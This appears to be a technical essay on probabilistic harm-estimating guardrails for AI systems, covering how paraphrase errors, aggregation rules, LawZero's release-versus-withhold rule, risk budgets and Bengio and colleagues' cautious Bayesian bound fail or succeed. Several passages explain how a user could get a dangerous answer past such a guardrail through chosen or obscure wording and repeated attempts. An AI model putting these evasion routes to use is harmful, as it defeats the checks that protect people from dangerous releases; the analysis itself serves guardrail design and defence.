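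*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method for extrapolating from a limited test. The method takes the ten highest probabilities of a bad output found in an evaluation, fits a line relating a score based on each probability to the logarithm of how rare it is, and predicts how extreme the worst case will become as the number of queries grows. Designers could apply the same method to the lowest harm estimates. However, the forecast uses only ten points, so it is sensitive to which queries the evaluation included. The evaluation may also be too small to reach the extreme tail.

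### Mean, maximum or abstention

A guardrail can reduce the user's choice by generating paraphrases itself and combining the estimates. The table compares several ways of doing this with a 1% threshold, ten wordings and a standard deviation of 0.5. "Half shared" means that half of the error variance is common to all ten wordings.

| Estimate that decides | 0.5% risk blocked, independent errors | 2% risk released, independent errors | 0.5% risk blocked, half shared | 2% risk released, half shared |
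|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single query | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Lowest of ten | almost never | 57% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Mean of ten, in log-odds | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 3% | 3% |
| Highest of ten | 57% | almost never | 35% | 0.1% |

Taking the highest estimate stops a user from exploiting one lucky wording, but it also makes the guardrail refuse answers it should allow. With ten wordings, a true probability of 0.5% yields a highest estimate of about 1.07% on average, so the guardrail refuses an answer that is only half as risky as the designers allow. With 100 wordings, the average rises to 1.73%. These mistaken refusals mainly affect answers near the threshold. When the true probability is 0.1%, the highest of ten estimates is only about 0.22%, and the system releases the answer.

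The mean does much better when errors are independent, because they largely cancel. Projection also averages the estimates from paraphrases, though usually as probabilities instead of log-odds. But averaging can't remove the error that the wordings share. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent judges would. The average of many paraphrases can therefore look precise, because it barely changes between batches, and still be almost as wrong as a single estimate.

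A user can still choose the wording that the guardrail paraphrases. If the paraphrases inherit half of their error variance from that wording, each average has a 3% chance of letting a 2% risk through, and the chance that at least one of ten separate attempts gets through is about 25%. To counter this, designers would need paraphrases that don't stay close to the user's phrasing, or a record of earlier attempts.

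The mean has a more serious weakness if one wording makes a danger clear and the others obscure it. Suppose nine estimates are 0.1% and one is 5%. The ordinary average is 0.59% and the average in log-odds is about 0.15%, so both rules release the answer, while the maximum rule blocks it. Under the earlier assumption, the 5% estimate is almost eight standard deviations from the others, so random noise is a poor explanation. More likely, the predictor detected something in that wording that it missed in the rest, or made a large error on that one.

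Pinneri and Louizos ran into a related problem when they trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Training toward the mean score often reduced label flips the most, but partly by pushing scores toward "safe". Accuracy on a standard safety test fell by 0.7% in the larger models and 1.3% in the smaller ones. A target set in log-odds worked better. If a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, they set the target near the lower quarter of the safety scores. With this method, accuracy rose by 2.8% in the larger models and 2.4% in the smaller ones.

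But if a few paraphrases looked much more dangerous than the rest, their rule moved the target toward the safer scores, so it would discount the lone 5% estimate. That may be reasonable for training on toxic language, where most outliers are mistakes, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release something that could kill people.

Whether abstaining when estimates disagree is a compromise depends on how the guardrail defines disagreement. Suppose it abstains whenever the highest odds are more than four times the lowest. With independent errors, the estimates for ten wordings would differ by that much 63% of the time whatever the true risk, so the system would refuse most harmless questions. If it abstains only when the estimates fall on both sides of the refusal threshold, it answers only when all ten are below it, just as under the maximum rule.

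When estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the maximum rule refuses, whereas a system that abstains can pass the case to a person or to slower reasoning. That seems the best use of disagreement, provided there are few enough such cases for somebody to handle. Refusing isn't always safe, for example when someone asks what to do after swallowing poison. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that situations where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

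### Comparing release with silence

LawZero's proposed rule doesn't apply a threshold to a single harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate the probability of harm twice, once supposing that the system releases its answer and once supposing that it returns "noprediction". The guardrail calculates

increase = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld),

counts any negative result as zero, and blocks the answer if the increase is at least α.

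Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.2% without the answer and 0.5% with it. The answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.92, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. If the threshold α is 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the guardrail blocks the answer. If a change of wording lowers both log-odds by 0.5, the estimates become 0.12% and 0.30%, but the increase is still 0.92 and the guardrail still blocks the answer. A rule that blocked any answer with an estimated probability of harm above 0.4% would block it under the first wording and allow it under the second.

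An error in only one of the two estimates doesn't cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the wording lowers the log-odds by 0.5 only in the estimate that assumes the answer is released, the increase falls to 0.42 and the system releases the answer. Independent errors in both estimates are worse than an error in one. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.71. The difference is less noisy than a single estimate only if the correlation between the errors is above 0.5.

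Errors about the user's circumstances, such as overestimating how likely this person is to hurt somebody anyway, probably affect the harm estimates both with and without the answer. Errors about what the answer would enable mainly affect the estimate with the answer. An obscure phrasing that hides how useful a procedure is would therefore lower that estimate and leave the other nearly unchanged, so the rule protects least against the kind of wording error that matters most here.

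Errors also have to be equal in log-odds to cancel. If a pull toward 50% added 0.2 percentage points to both estimates in the example, they would become 0.4% and 0.7%. The increase in log-odds would drop to 0.56, and the guardrail would release the answer even though both harm estimates had gone up.

The rule measures relative change, so its strictness depends on the background risk. With α at 0.69, an answer that raises a probability from 30% to 45% passes, while one that raises it from one in a million to three in a million doesn't. Bengio and colleagues limit refusals over such tiny increases by clipping, which raises any probability below a small value ε to ε. If ε is one in 100,000, both of the tiny probabilities become ε and the increase is zero. Clipping also removes disagreements between wordings when their estimates are all below ε, which is harmless only if the designers set ε low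 enough that they don't care about risks below it.

### When acceptable risks add up

A guardrail can make every decision correctly and still allow too much harm in total. If a system releases 100 answers, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing an injury, each answer's risk is below a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one injury is about 60%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They distinguish α, which limits a single release, from a second threshold for the whole deployment, and note that many locally acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. Even a guardrail with the exact posterior could allow releases that together exceed the second threshold. They have to assume in their safety argument that this doesn't happen, and they say that designers must check this for each harm and each way of deploying the system. The predictor's context may include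 earlier queries, which would help it detect when a new answer is dangerous in combination with old ones.

They suggest dividing the total allowance among the releases, either equally or through a running risk budget, but leave the design to future work. Incoherent estimates would make such a budget hard to use. Suppose the whole deployment is allowed to double the odds of harm, an allowance of 0.69 in log-odds, and the increases from separate releases add up. Each of 1,000 releases would then get an equal share of about 0.0007. A wording error of 0.5 is more than 700 times that share.

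A running budget that deducted the increase computed by the rule for each release would have a further problem, because the rule counts negative increases as zero. Errors that overstate the increase would use up the budget, and errors in the other direction would never restore it. Even if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.99, about 25 completely harmless answers would exhaust the budget. Keeping the negative values would let random errors cancel, but it wouldn't correct for selection, since a user who keeps the lowest of several estimates also has the smallest amount deducted.

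### Caution about theories

A guardrail could also be cautious about which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; published in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) addresses how to bound the probability of harm under the true theory when nobody knows which theory is true. The posterior estimate averages over theories, so a theory that predicts disaster but has low posterior probability may have little influence on it. The paper proposes using the highest harm estimate from any credible theory instead.

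Their main bound ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. This α is different from LawZero's threshold. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability under any remaining theory.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and give an action harm probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%. The average is about 0.66%, which is below a 1% refusal threshold. If α is 0.1, the third theory is excluded because 5% is less than a tenth of the total, and the bound, which is the highest harm probability among the remaining theories, is 0.5%. If α is 0.01, the third theory stays and the bound is 10%. The bound can therefore be lower than the average if α is too high.

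The guarantee holds if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step and the bound is never below the true harm probability. The proof doesn't require the data to be independent or to come from a fixed source. If the data meet both conditions, a simpler bound is the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. This bound is at least the true harm probability after enough data, but the theorem doesn't show how much is enough.

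Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features increased the reward, so there were 1,024 possible lists, and the agent updated its beliefs about them after each reward. If a reward exceeded a set level, the device exploded and the episode ended. The agent favoured actions with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

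One guardrail used the average over theories and another used the true list. With a strict threshold, the averaging guardrail prevented all deaths, but with looser thresholds the agent died often. The cautious bound's performance depended heavily on α. At low values, it rejected almost every action, which prevented most deaths but left little reward. At high values, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At middling values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

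In this setting, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but this was partly misleading because the good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a high α usually produced an underestimate. The guardrail that used the true harm probabilities also allowed many deaths with a threshold of 10%. Risk accumulates over steps, so if every action carried exactly a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

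In his summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio notes that the simulation had few enough theories to calculate every posterior exactly. Its estimates therefore had no errors caused by wording. The bound protects against uncertainty about what the world is like, and it could cover real ambiguity in a word such as "harm" if each interpretation were treated as a separate theory. But two paraphrases with the same meaning have the same harm probability under every theory, so exact calculation gives them the same bound, and the bound's caution does not address errors caused by wording.

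A trained network could give different bounds for different wordings of the same query. In the three-theory example with α at 0.01, suppose a new wording lowers the network's estimate of the harm probability under the third theory from 10% to 0.8%. The highest estimate is now 0.8%, so a system with a 1% threshold would allow the action. A wording that made the network underestimate the third theory's posterior probability could have the same effect by removing that theory from the set. Bengio and colleagues list errors in a learned predictor as an open problem.

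Designers could take the highest estimate across both theories and wordings, but each maximum would add its own overestimate, and the simulated guardrail already rejected nearly everything at its most cautious settings. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help the system learn which actions it can safely allow.
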